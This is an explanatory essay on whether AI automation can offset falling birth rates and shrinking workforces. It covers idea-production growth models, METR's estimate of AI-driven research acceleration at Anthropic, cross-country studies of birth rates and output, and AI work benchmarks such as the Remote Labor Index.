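If machines make more of the same goods, people soon have all they want, and the price falls faster than the quantity rises. Nearly all spending then goes to human services, even though people never cared very much about them. In the last column, one assumption is different: each additional unit is a new product that people enjoy as much as the first. Its price therefore does not fall, and the labour share falls towards zero.

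Jones and Tonetti's model matches the middle column because its list of tasks is fixed. If people always keep 3 per cent of the tasks, the labour share eventually rises to 100 per cent. Restrepo's model matches the last column because the value of supplementary work levels off while machine output keeps growing.

The labour share can also fall for a long time before it reaches either end. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating more of them raises capital's share by more than the Baumol effect reduces it, and labour's share recovers only if automation stops spreading to new tasks.

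Trammell expects people to choose new machine-made goods over human services. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough yurts, yoghurt and horses would spend the rest of their money on singers. People became far richer, but they found other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. Some things that machines cannot multiply will also compete with human services for people's money. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of US GDP, twice as much as all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation.

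Imas replies that most people in the past were too poor to care who made their shirts, and that rich households today spend relatively more on services with a human element. Trammell accepts that rich and poor households differ in this way at any one time. But today's rich households choose among today's goods, so their spending is weak evidence of what people will buy once machines have invented new ones. Trammell has the better argument about the labour share in the distant future, and Imas concedes that it may well shrink. Imas's claim that many people will move into jobs in these services when other goods become cheap is easier to defend for the next few decades.

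Even a high labour share would not guarantee most people a living because, as Trammell notes, a few top entertainers could earn most of it. In the ten-task economy, if only one of the ten workers can do the last task, the labour share is 100 per cent but the other nine earn nothing.

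## People as the source of new ideas

People make discoveries as well as goods and services. This gives population a second role in growth forecasts, because a larger population has more researchers. Any number of people can use an idea at once. Every workshop in the world can copy a better design for a lathe, but the lathe itself serves only one workshop. One more inventor can therefore raise everybody's income, while one more lathe operator adds to the output of one workshop.

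### The equation for new ideas

Economists usually write the number of new ideas per year as

new ideas = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, which determines total factor productivity, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many people make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people find the easiest ideas first. Dividing both sides by *A* gives its growth rate:

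growth of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, this rate falls as ideas accumulate, unless the number of researchers grows too. The rate stays constant only if *L*^λ grows as fast as *A*^(1−φ), so λ times the growth of *L* must equal (1 − φ) times the growth of *A*. If researchers are a fixed share of the population, it follows that

long-run growth of *A* = λ × population growth ÷ (1 − φ)

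In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how quickly ideas become harder to find. For example, they found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses their case studies in *The End of Economic Growth* (2022) to set 1 − φ at about 3, if λ is 1. With that value, an economy needs eight times as many researchers each time productivity doubles to keep growing at the same rate.

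With these values, a population that grows by 1 per cent a year supports productivity growth of only 0.33 per cent a year, which doubles living standards in about 210 years. American incomes have grown much faster than that. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights Jones's explanation that about 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary changes, such as a rise in the share of people who work in research, which can't continue for ever.

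### When the population shrinks

For a population that falls by 1 per cent a year, the long-run formula would give productivity growth of −0.33 per cent. That would be wrong, because people do not forget what they already know. The remaining researchers keep adding ideas, but fewer each year, so living standards approach a ceiling while the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. If γ stands for λ ÷ (1 − φ), the ceiling is

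final income ÷ income today = (1 + *g* ÷ (γ × *d*))^(γ ÷ λ)

where *g* is the current growth rate of income per person and *d* is the rate at which the population declines. If both are 1 per cent, γ is a third and λ is 1, the result is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Across the plausible parameter values, Jones finds that incomes would end up 60 to 90 per cent higher than today and then stop growing.

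Jones's equations also give the path towards that ceiling. The table uses the same parameters, with income per person starting at 1 and initially growing by 1 per cent a year.

| Population growth per year | Income after 100 years | Income after 200 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 1.83 | 2.72 | Grows by 0.33% a year |
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.91 | Grows without limit, but ever more slowly |
| −1% | 1.43 | 1.53 | Never exceeds 1.59 |

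After a century, the growing population is more than seven times as large as the shrinking one, but its members are only 28 per cent richer. Steady growth of 1 per cent a year would have made them 2.7 times as rich as today. Over that century, the growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore reduces incomes more than the fall in population does.

A country can also use ideas from abroad, so its supply of ideas depends on the population of all the countries that produce them. A low birth rate in Portugal hardly affects the supply of ideas available in Portugal. The European Commission can assume steady productivity growth up to 2070 despite a shrinking EU population, but in Jones's model that growth could not continue indefinitely unless research effort kept growing somewhere.

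Jones's model is very simple. It has no machines, everybody produces goods and ideas at the same time, and in the basic version the population falls at a constant rate for ever. The model also assumes that knowledge never disappears. If it did, living standards would fall instead of levelling off. Jones thinks better education is unlikely to make up for fewer people in the long run, because 16 years of schooling would have to make each generation more capable than the last without end.

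The older growth models of the 1990s set φ at 1, which means past discoveries make new ones just enough easier to keep growth constant with a constant population. A shrinking population still leads to stagnation in those models, but incomes first rise to 2.7 times today's level. The Empty Planet result therefore holds whether or not ideas become harder to find. It does require the population to fall without end, and demographers know much less about births in 2200 than about the workforce of 2040.

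Jones also considers a model in which parents choose how many children to have. Parents ignore the benefit to everyone of the discoveries their children might make, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies for parents, but it might act too late. As knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, one more person's ideas add less and less to existing knowledge. In Jones's example, once productivity growth has dropped to about 0.1 per cent a year, the population declines and incomes stagnate even under the best possible policy.

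Jones says these results are not a forecast, and names AI as one reason the Empty Planet might not happen. If machines can find ideas, growth could continue even as the population declines.

### When machines do research

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones add automation to the idea equation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, research, like the production of goods, consists of many tasks, and when machines take over some of them, researchers can spend more time on the rest.

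Suppose machines are plentiful and take over 1 per cent of the remaining research tasks each year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Effective research effort then grows by 2 per cent a year even if the number of researchers stays the same. If 1 − φ is 3, productivity grows by 0.67 per cent a year. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, research effort still grows by 1 per cent and productivity by 0.33 per cent. A growing population provided the same productivity growth without automation. Fairly slow automation of research, if it continued, would prevent the stagnation in Jones's model.

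If machines can do every research task, the supply of new ideas depends on compute instead of the number of researchers. A richer economy can buy more compute, which produces more ideas, which make the economy richer still. Aghion and colleagues show that this feedback can accelerate growth so fast that output becomes infinite by a finite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so something missing from the model would have to stop the acceleration first.

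Whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends on the size of each round. If the compute used for research doubles and γ is a third, productivity eventually rises by 26 per cent. Firms respond by investing more, which raises output further. The size of this further rise depends on labour's share of income in the rest of the economy, which here has a Cobb–Douglas production function.

| Labour share outside research | Rise in output after research compute doubles | Next round of the loop |
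|---|---|---|
| 65% | 43% | Smaller |
| 33% | 100% | The same size |
| 20% | 217% | Larger |

In the first row, output rises by 43 per cent, so the economy can buy 43 per cent more compute for research at the same share of spending. That is less than the doubling that started the loop, so growth fades. With these numbers, explosive growth would require machines to automate research and also take over so much other work that labour's share fell below a third. In the fully automated economy that Restrepo describes, where labour's share falls towards zero, even a small γ would be enough.

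### The case for explosive growth

A similar feedback loop used to run through people. For thousands of years, higher output fed more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further, so growth accelerated. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI could restore it, because an economy that can turn output into artificial workers no longer depends on birth rates.

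Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30 per cent a year. Besides the feedback loop, they give two reasons to think so. The number of AI workers could grow very quickly even without new ideas, and automating many tasks quickly would itself raise output sharply. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two similar effects in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). Growth usually speeds up if AI can produce goods, because capital can then reproduce itself, and it speeds up further if AI can also do research, because capital can then improve itself.

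The exponent φ already allows for the objection that ideas keep getting harder to find, and growth can still explode if the rest of the economy needs little labour. The difficulty also varies greatly between fields. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chip density imply a value of about 0.2 for 1 − φ, compared with 3 for the economy as a whole, so extra effort has produced far more progress in chip research than in most research. The loop could therefore run fast in computing even if it stalled elsewhere.

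Experiments also take time. If developing a drug takes one year of thinking and four years of waiting for trial results, a machine that thinks instantly cuts the total from five years to four. More machines can run more trials at once, but they can't make patients recover or relapse sooner. Better simulations might eventually replace some trials, though somebody would first have to check the simulations against real trials.

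Even in AI research, where experiments run on computers, the supply of chips limits how many ideas researchers can test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes research labour ten times as productive, progress is only 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, but ten times as fast if compute also increases tenfold. This formula is optimistic in one respect, because it puts no upper limit on the gains from extra labour. If experiments were a bottleneck, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, extra labour would eventually add nothing.

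Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They were unsure about regulation, physical bottlenecks and how fast automation could happen. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Their argument is about AI that can replace people in nearly all work, and it includes no date for when such AI will exist.

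### AI research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from the AI company Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

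METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It measured improvement with an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the central estimate to 1.4.

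AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason step by step. METR's baseline falls almost entirely after that date, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but expects that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

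Outsiders cannot check this guess properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That would be important evidence against the objections above, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

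Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI caused the doubling. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to be more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also means that new ideas become harder to find sooner, which raises the requirement to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

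Tadepalli challenges one step in this reasoning. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic also had good reason to buy more compute for experiments once AI had made its researchers faster. If it bought proportionally more, AI assistance directly accounts for less than half of the speed-up. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress at 2.5 times the old rate requires 5.3 times as much research labour if compute for experiments follows its old trend, but only 2.2 times as much if experiments get three times that compute. AI might still be the underlying cause, since it made the extra chips worth buying, but a company that could not get them would see a much smaller acceleration.

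Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share was below 1 per cent in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Both figures are based on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

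Claude leading 26 per cent of the work would not be enough to explain a doubling of progress. Even if Claude did that share instantly and people spread their time over the other 74 per cent, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain must therefore come from AI helping with work that people lead, or from causes other than AI. Globaia, summarising METR's findings, likewise reports that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

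Claude's research judgement has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This matters for the idea equation because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that would otherwise stay with people and limit the whole process.

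### Research outside AI

In the idea equation, Cotra's estimate means that AI has added as much to research labour at one company as increasing the number of researchers at least tenfold would. The increase might have to be more than tenfold because additional people would duplicate some of each other's work. A population growing by 1 per cent a year would take about 230 years to become ten times as large. If AI could have the same effect on research in general, it would matter far more than any plausible change in birth rates.

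But AI research is unusually easy to speed up with AI. Most of the work is programming, a benchmark can score many results automatically, and researchers can often run an experiment without leaving their desks. The same chips can run both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments. Formal mathematics shares some of these advantages, but a plant breeder has to wait for the harvest, and a cancer researcher has to follow patients for years. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not carry over to more complicated work.

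Faster progress in AI also does little for national productivity until people use the better models. Suppose computing supplies a tenth of the ideas behind productivity growth of 1 per cent a year. If progress in computing doubles and nothing else changes, productivity grows by 1.1 per cent a year. A larger effect would require AI to speed up research in medicine, energy and manufacturing as well, and METR did not study those fields.

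## Whether automation makes up for missing workers

In the European Commission's forecasts, technology improves at the same pace however many workers there are, so a smaller workforce always means less output than a larger one would produce. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reasons similarly. It expects its members to have 52 people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age in 2060, almost three times as many as in 1980, and warns that ageing threatens "the very engine of economic growth".

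But if firms automate more when workers are scarce, technology will improve faster in countries that age faster, making up for some or all of the lost output. Birth rates have differed widely between countries since 1950, so economists can look for this effect in historical data.

### Ageing and robots

In a 2017 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo, who developed the task model, compared how much countries aged between 1990 and 2015 with how fast their economies grew. They reported no sign that countries that aged more had grown more slowly.

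Acemoglu and Restrepo's second study, from 2022, offers a reason. Younger workers do more of the tasks that industrial machinery can take over, so an ageing country runs short of the people robots can replace most easily. They found that ageing countries adopted robots and other automation technology faster, as did ageing commuting zones, which are areas of the United States where most residents both live and work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* adds that the countries with the highest old-age dependency ratios also have the most robots per worker.

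Ageing countries tend to be rich, and rich countries can afford more robots whatever their age structure. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that ageing made the most difference to robot use in industries that employ many young and middle-aged people, which is harder to explain by wealth. Their work is good evidence that firms respond to ageing, but it doesn't show that the response is large enough to make up for the missing workers. A country can install thousands of robots and still produce less than it would have with more young workers.

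### Seventy years of birth rates

In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) tested whether slower workforce growth hurts total output. They compared economic growth with the birth rate 20 years earlier, measured as births per 100 residents, rather than with current workforce growth, because a booming economy enlarges its own workforce by attracting young migrants. Babies born in 1950, for example, started work around 1970, and their parents could hardly have known how the economy would grow after that.

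Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether countries with lower birth rates in 1950 grew faster between 1970 and 2020, after allowing for differences in income and in the number of younger and older adults in 1970. Their main sample has 107 countries with more than a million people each, excluding tax havens and countries in crisis. One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with about 26 per cent higher output per adult aged 20 to 70. The United States had 1.6 fewer births per 100 people than Mexico in 1950, which on this estimate accounts for about three quarters of the difference between their growth rates since 1970.

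The table compares these estimates with what the Commission's formula would predict if only the number of workers changed. It shows the effect, 70 years later, of one fewer birth per 100 people.

| | Working-age adults | Output per working-age adult | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's formula, capital fixed | −22% | +9% | −15% |
| Commission's formula, capital adjusted | −22% | 0 | −22% |
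| Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates | −22% | +26% | About 0 |

Contrary to the formula, countries with lower birth rates ended up with more capital.

The estimates are less certain than the table suggests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for output per adult runs from 1 to 56 per cent. For total output it runs from a loss of about a fifth to a gain of almost a third, so this comparison alone does not rule out a loss of 15 per cent. Comparisons over two 25-year periods are more precise and show that a large loss is unlikely.

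The result also depends on which other factors the calculation adjusts for. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for education, urbanisation or continent separately, the gain in output per adult is still around 20 per cent. When they adjust for all three together, it drops to 4 per cent and they can no longer distinguish it from zero. They reply that 107 countries are too few to separate so many influences. That may well be right, but then the data can't rule out that something about East Asia or Europe caused both low birth rates and fast growth.

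The American evidence is more robust. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 722 commuting zones, using wages adjusted for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with 16 per cent higher wage growth between 1960 and 2020. With all the adjustments, the figure is 7 per cent, still clearly above zero. Total earnings in these areas did not fall significantly. The effect is weaker than in comparisons between countries, partly because local differences in birth rates faded faster, so the workforce shrank less. It is also weaker in small labour markets than in large ones.

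### How fewer workers could mean more output

It is easy to see why scarce workers might each produce more, but less obvious why the whole economy would produce as much as before. Acemoglu and colleagues explain this with a model of a company that develops automation technology. The company bears the full cost of its research, but some of the benefit goes to its customers, so it does less research than would be best for the economy. When young workers become scarce, labour-saving machines are worth more and the company does more research. This moves the economy closer to the best level, and the gain can outweigh the loss of workers. If the number of young workers falls by 1 per cent,

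percentage change in output = −*s* × (1 − *x* ÷ *z*)

where *s* is the share of output that young workers receive, *x* measures how strongly further automation reduces the value of an extra young worker, and *z* measures how quickly the gains from further automation diminish. Suppose *s* is 0.3. If technology does not respond at all, *x* is zero and output falls by 0.3 per cent. If *x* equals *z*, output stays the same, and if *x* is twice *z*, it rises by 0.3 per cent. Any of these is possible in theory.

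Acemoglu and colleagues looked at exports, jobs and patents to check whether technology responded to lower birth rates. Countries with lower birth rates shifted their exports towards high-tech products. American areas with lower birth rates shifted jobs from industries that need a lot of labour to those that do a lot of research.

Researchers compared the text of each patent with descriptions of what people do in different occupations, and classed the 10% of patents that matched the most occupations as automation technology. Countries with lower birth rates had a larger share of these patents, but the difference is statistically significant only in the first decade. The evidence is stronger for patents in computing and communications. Patents are an imperfect measure because they record where somebody invented a machine, and a country short of workers can buy machines from abroad.

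Total factor productivity rose by about 16 per cent within 50 years of a fall in the birth rate of one birth per 100 people. That is more than enough to offset the direct loss of output from a smaller workforce, which was about 9 per cent by then. However, measured productivity rises whenever output holds up while the workforce shrinks, whether or not automation is the cause.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore tested other causes. Lower birth rates did not bring more women into work. In American commuting zones, they raised the share of college graduates by about 2 percentage points, but that would explain only about 1.5 points of a wage gain of more than 10 per cent. A faster move out of farming did not explain the results either.

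Other researchers have found similar responses in particular places. When the United States stopped admitting Mexican farm workers under the bracero programme, farms adopted more machinery. French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later produced more patents for labour-saving technology. China's one-child policy applied only to the Han majority, and provinces with a larger Han share of the population grew faster between 1978 and 1998.

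### Soldiers and civilians

A low birth rate makes a population both smaller and older. To separate these effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared the deaths of soldiers and civilians in the Second World War across 31 countries. The soldiers who died were mostly young men, while the civilians were of all ages. Losing 1 per cent of the 1935 population as soldiers went with about 10 per cent higher GDP per person in 1985. The same loss of civilians went with about 4 per cent lower GDP per person, though that difference is within the margin of error. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that firms automate because young workers are scarce, and that a smaller population has no such benefit by itself.

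This is their weakest evidence. A 10 per cent gain in income seems too large an effect for the loss of 1 per cent of the population, and the calculation adjusts only for countries' pre-war incomes. Poland, for example, lost far more civilians than soldiers and then spent four decades under communist rule, which surely also affected its income in 1985.

### Objections to the birth-rate study

*Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig, 2026) collects three economists' assessments of the study for the Science Media Center, a German organisation that gathers experts' comments for journalists. The economists disagree about how convincing the historical analysis is and are unsure whether it applies to the ageing now under way, but they accept that low birth rates do not have to cause economic losses. Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University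 of Economics and Business, praises the methods but says the central finding is not entirely new. Earlier research had already found other ways societies compensate for fewer births: more people work, smaller generations get a better education, and governments can spend more on infrastructure that promotes growth.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, doubts that scarcity stimulates innovation in general. People are consumers as well as workers, and a firm invests in robots only if somebody will buy what they make. Smith cites earlier work by Acemoglu himself and Joshua Linn, who found that population growth increases innovation in medicines because it enlarges the market. The objection is weaker when a single country's population shrinks, because its exporters can sell to the rest of the world, than when nearly every country's population shrinks at once.

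Comparing countries such as Japan and Nigeria cannot show whether falling birth rates have slowed invention worldwide, because that would have slowed growth in every country. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results contradict models in which larger populations drive growth. But the results are only weak evidence against Jones's model of ideas, in which growth depends on the combined population of all the countries that do research.

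Some studies have found that ageing reduces growth, including Maestas, Mullen and Powell's study of American states. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that its results depend on the choice of adjustments and on whether the sample includes Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C. They also point out that such studies usually cover shorter periods. Both findings could be true if an economy loses output at first and recovers as firms adapt.

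Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the decline now expected in some countries is much larger than any in the data. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), China's working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100. That is a 70 per cent drop, compared with 22 per cent in the table above. In the Commission's formula, with capital fixed, China's output would stay unchanged only if total factor productivity were 2.2 times as high as it otherwise would be. That requires about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth every year for 75 years, on top of the 0.8 per cent the Commission assumes for European countries in the long run.

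### Which workers are missing

Automation can replace missing workers only if machines can do the jobs those workers would have done. In *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Rees (2026) finds that AI and robots can most easily replace people in industries with young workforces, such as finance. There is less scope for automation in agriculture and health, which have older workforces and employ many people.

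Suppose ten nurses retire from a hospital in the same year that a bank replaces ten analysts with AI. The economy has lost ten workers and ten jobs, so the totals still match. But the hospital is short of staff, and the analysts are out of work until they retrain. If few of them want to become nurses, a labour shortage and unemployment can coexist for years.

In *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, André and Schief use the OECD's international survey of adult skills to measure how exposed workers of different ages are to AI. Their overall measure includes work AI can take over and work it can help people do. It is highest in the middle of working life, though age matters less once they account for education, occupation and country. Exposure to automation alone falls rapidly with age.

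This result can support either side. An ageing workforce has fewer people in jobs that AI could automate, which limits how much output AI can add. But an ageing country mainly lacks young people, and AI is best at replacing young people's work. If banks and software firms need fewer recruits because of AI, more of the small generation now leaving school could go into nursing, which would ease hospital shortages, provided that hospitals pay enough to attract them. Robots that could do care work would remove much of the mismatch, so Rees's finding reflects a limit of current technology.

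### A simulation of 17 regions

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates the world economy up to 2100, using 17 regions that cover 99 per cent of the world's population. People in the model work, save, have children and retire, and capital moves freely between regions. Each region decides every year whether to switch to the most automated technology available. Switching pays off sooner where labour is expensive and capital is cheap.

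Benzell and colleagues model automation as a rise in capital's share of output, which was 34 per cent in the United States in 2017. In their scenarios, that share reaches 37 per cent by 2050 if recent trends continue, 44 per cent with accelerated automation and 60 per cent with what they call transformative AI. In the transformative AI scenario, low-skilled workers receive 10 per cent of output, down from 22 per cent in 2017.

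To measure the effect of demography, they ran the model with the United Nations' population projections from 2017 and again with those from 2024. The 2024 projections have 8.9 per cent fewer people in 2100, and with them the model's world output in that year is 10 per cent lower. Output per worker grows at 2.1 per cent a year in both runs. So in this model output scales with the number of people, the opposite of what Acemoglu and colleagues found in the historical data.

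The two papers differ because Benzell and colleagues assume that a shortage of workers does not speed up invention. Regions can adopt automation earlier, but population change has little effect on when they do. Like the Commission, they use a Cobb–Douglas production function, so a region too small to affect the world return to capital eventually loses half its output if it loses half its workers, whether capital's share is 34 or 60 per cent. Production depends on people even in their transformative scenario, unlike in Restrepo's automated economy.

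The simulation is more informative about where investment goes. In earlier work, Benzell and Ye found that transformative AI raises American output in 2050 by 71 per cent but barely changes world output that year, because the United States draws capital away from regions that delay automation. In the new simulation, output per person in Sub-Saharan Africa falls from 5.9 per cent of the American level in 2017 to 4.6 per cent in 2100 if current trends continue, and to 1.6 per cent with transformative AI. Countries with plenty of young workers could fall further behind because their labour is cheap.

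The International Monetary Fund has a similar worry about Asia, where it says AI could help offset shrinking workforces if adoption is even across countries and does not deepen existing disparities (AsiaOne, *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem*, 2026). Benzell and Ye's earlier work included China among the regions that delay automation because their labour is cheap. That fits poorly with the present, since China leads the world in developing and adopting robots, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative.

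### Opposite effects on the return to capital

People who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which makes capital plentiful and reduces its return. AI gives investors something new to invest those savings in, which raises returns. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* proves that the two forces push returns in opposite directions whatever people's preferences are. In the simulation by Benzell and colleagues, using the newer population projection, the return to capital falls from 5.9 per cent in 2017 to 1.6 per cent by 2100 if automation continues as before, but stands at 6.1 per cent with transformative AI.

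Ageing may help to pay for automation, because older people's savings lower the cost of building data centres and robots. This would happen even if firms did not respond to labour shortages.

AI can also affect the number of future workers. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI raises wages, and couples with higher incomes have slightly more children. Longer lives reduce the birth rate because people save more for old age and spend more of their time working. According to the paper, AI would reduce both wages and births only if the elasticity of substitution were well above standard estimates.

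### Why partial automation is a poor guide

Those standard estimates are based on technologies, such as industrial robots and office software, that could do only some of people's work, so they cannot show the elasticity for a machine that can do every job. The record of birth rates since 1950 has the same limitation.

In that record, a shortage of young workers raised wages, and higher wages gave firms a reason to automate. If machines could do everything, employers could rent compute instead of raising wages, so workers would no longer gain from being scarce. Total output might still hold up well as the population shrank, as it did in the past.

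Wages could therefore help tell the two situations apart. In American commuting zones, lower birth rates led to wages 7 to 16 per cent higher. If places with few young workers keep producing as much as others but stop paying more, machines have probably begun to limit wages there.

Advanced AI would also change who gains from automation. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, automation reduces the value of young workers' labour but makes older, skilled workers more productive, because the two groups do different tasks. An ageing society has many older, skilled workers, which is one reason it can benefit from automation. If AI could do their tasks too, the gains would go to the owners of capital instead.

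Full automation might even undermine itself. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output going into investment and leave a smaller share for consumers. AI companies could then earn too little from new products to justify developing them. This resembles Smith's objection about missing customers, but here the cause is the smaller share of output going to consumption. Past automation gives little evidence on this, since most people kept earning wages and spending them.

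### Which comes first

Even if AI can eventually replace every missing worker, it may do so too late or too early. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the economy responded slowly to a drop in births. After 40 years, output per adult had risen by about three quarters of the gain they found after 60 years, and by then the smaller generation had been of working age for two decades. Ruggles expects the American workforce to start shrinking in the 2030s, and nobody knows whether AI will be able to do most jobs before or after that.

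Suppose a country has 100 workers in 2026 and employers want that many at current pay. The workforce shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. At some point, AI becomes good enough to reduce the number of workers employers want by 3 per cent a year. These rates are invented, but they show how much the timing of that change matters.

| Year | Workers available | Workers wanted if AI takes off in 2030 | Workers wanted if AI takes off in 2040 |
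|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2040 | 93 | 74 | 100 |
| 2050 | 89 | 54 | 74 |

If AI takes off in 2030, the country never has a serious shortage of workers. Retirements absorb some of the fall in demand, but by 2040 there are 19 more workers than employers want at current pay, and either wages fall or people lose their jobs. If AI takes off in 2040, the shortage grows for 14 years, until employers lack 7 workers out of 100. It then disappears in less than three years.

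The second case is hard to plan for. If a government responds to the shortage in 2038 by training more nurses or admitting more migrants, many of them will start work just as demand falls. But if it does nothing because it expects robots, and the robots are late, its hospitals will be short of staff for much longer.

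## How much paid work AI does now

To predict whether it will have too few workers or too many, a country needs to know how much work AI can already take over. At the end of 2026, AI can do a good deal of professional work in tests, but employment statistics show only small effects. These findings are compatible because a model may pass a test that resembles somebody's job before any employer uses it for that job, and a firm that uses AI heavily may still keep all its staff.

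### Tests built from paid work

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that professionals had done on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The projects include redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

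An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files. Trained reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects, as Mazeika (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic now has a newer model, so the best rate today is probably higher.

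Part of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. In the first tests, an agent could spend at most $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and take up to 24 hours, while a second AI agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. The actual cost is lower because most attempts end before reaching the limit, but someone also has to check all the results to find the good ones.

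AI models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and say which is better. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports that GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9 per cent in December 2025. The same model passed no more than 2.5 per cent of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

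Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between the two tests' results to the content and context of their tasks. Many GDPval tasks require a document, spreadsheet or slides, while freelance projects often require videos, 3D models and sets of files that must match. The gap is a reason not to treat any one percentage as the share of work that AI can do.

Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (February 2026) reviewed both in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not mean AI could do a digital profession from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In a real job, somebody first has to work out what the client needs. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to clients, and work that clients can judge only after a long time.

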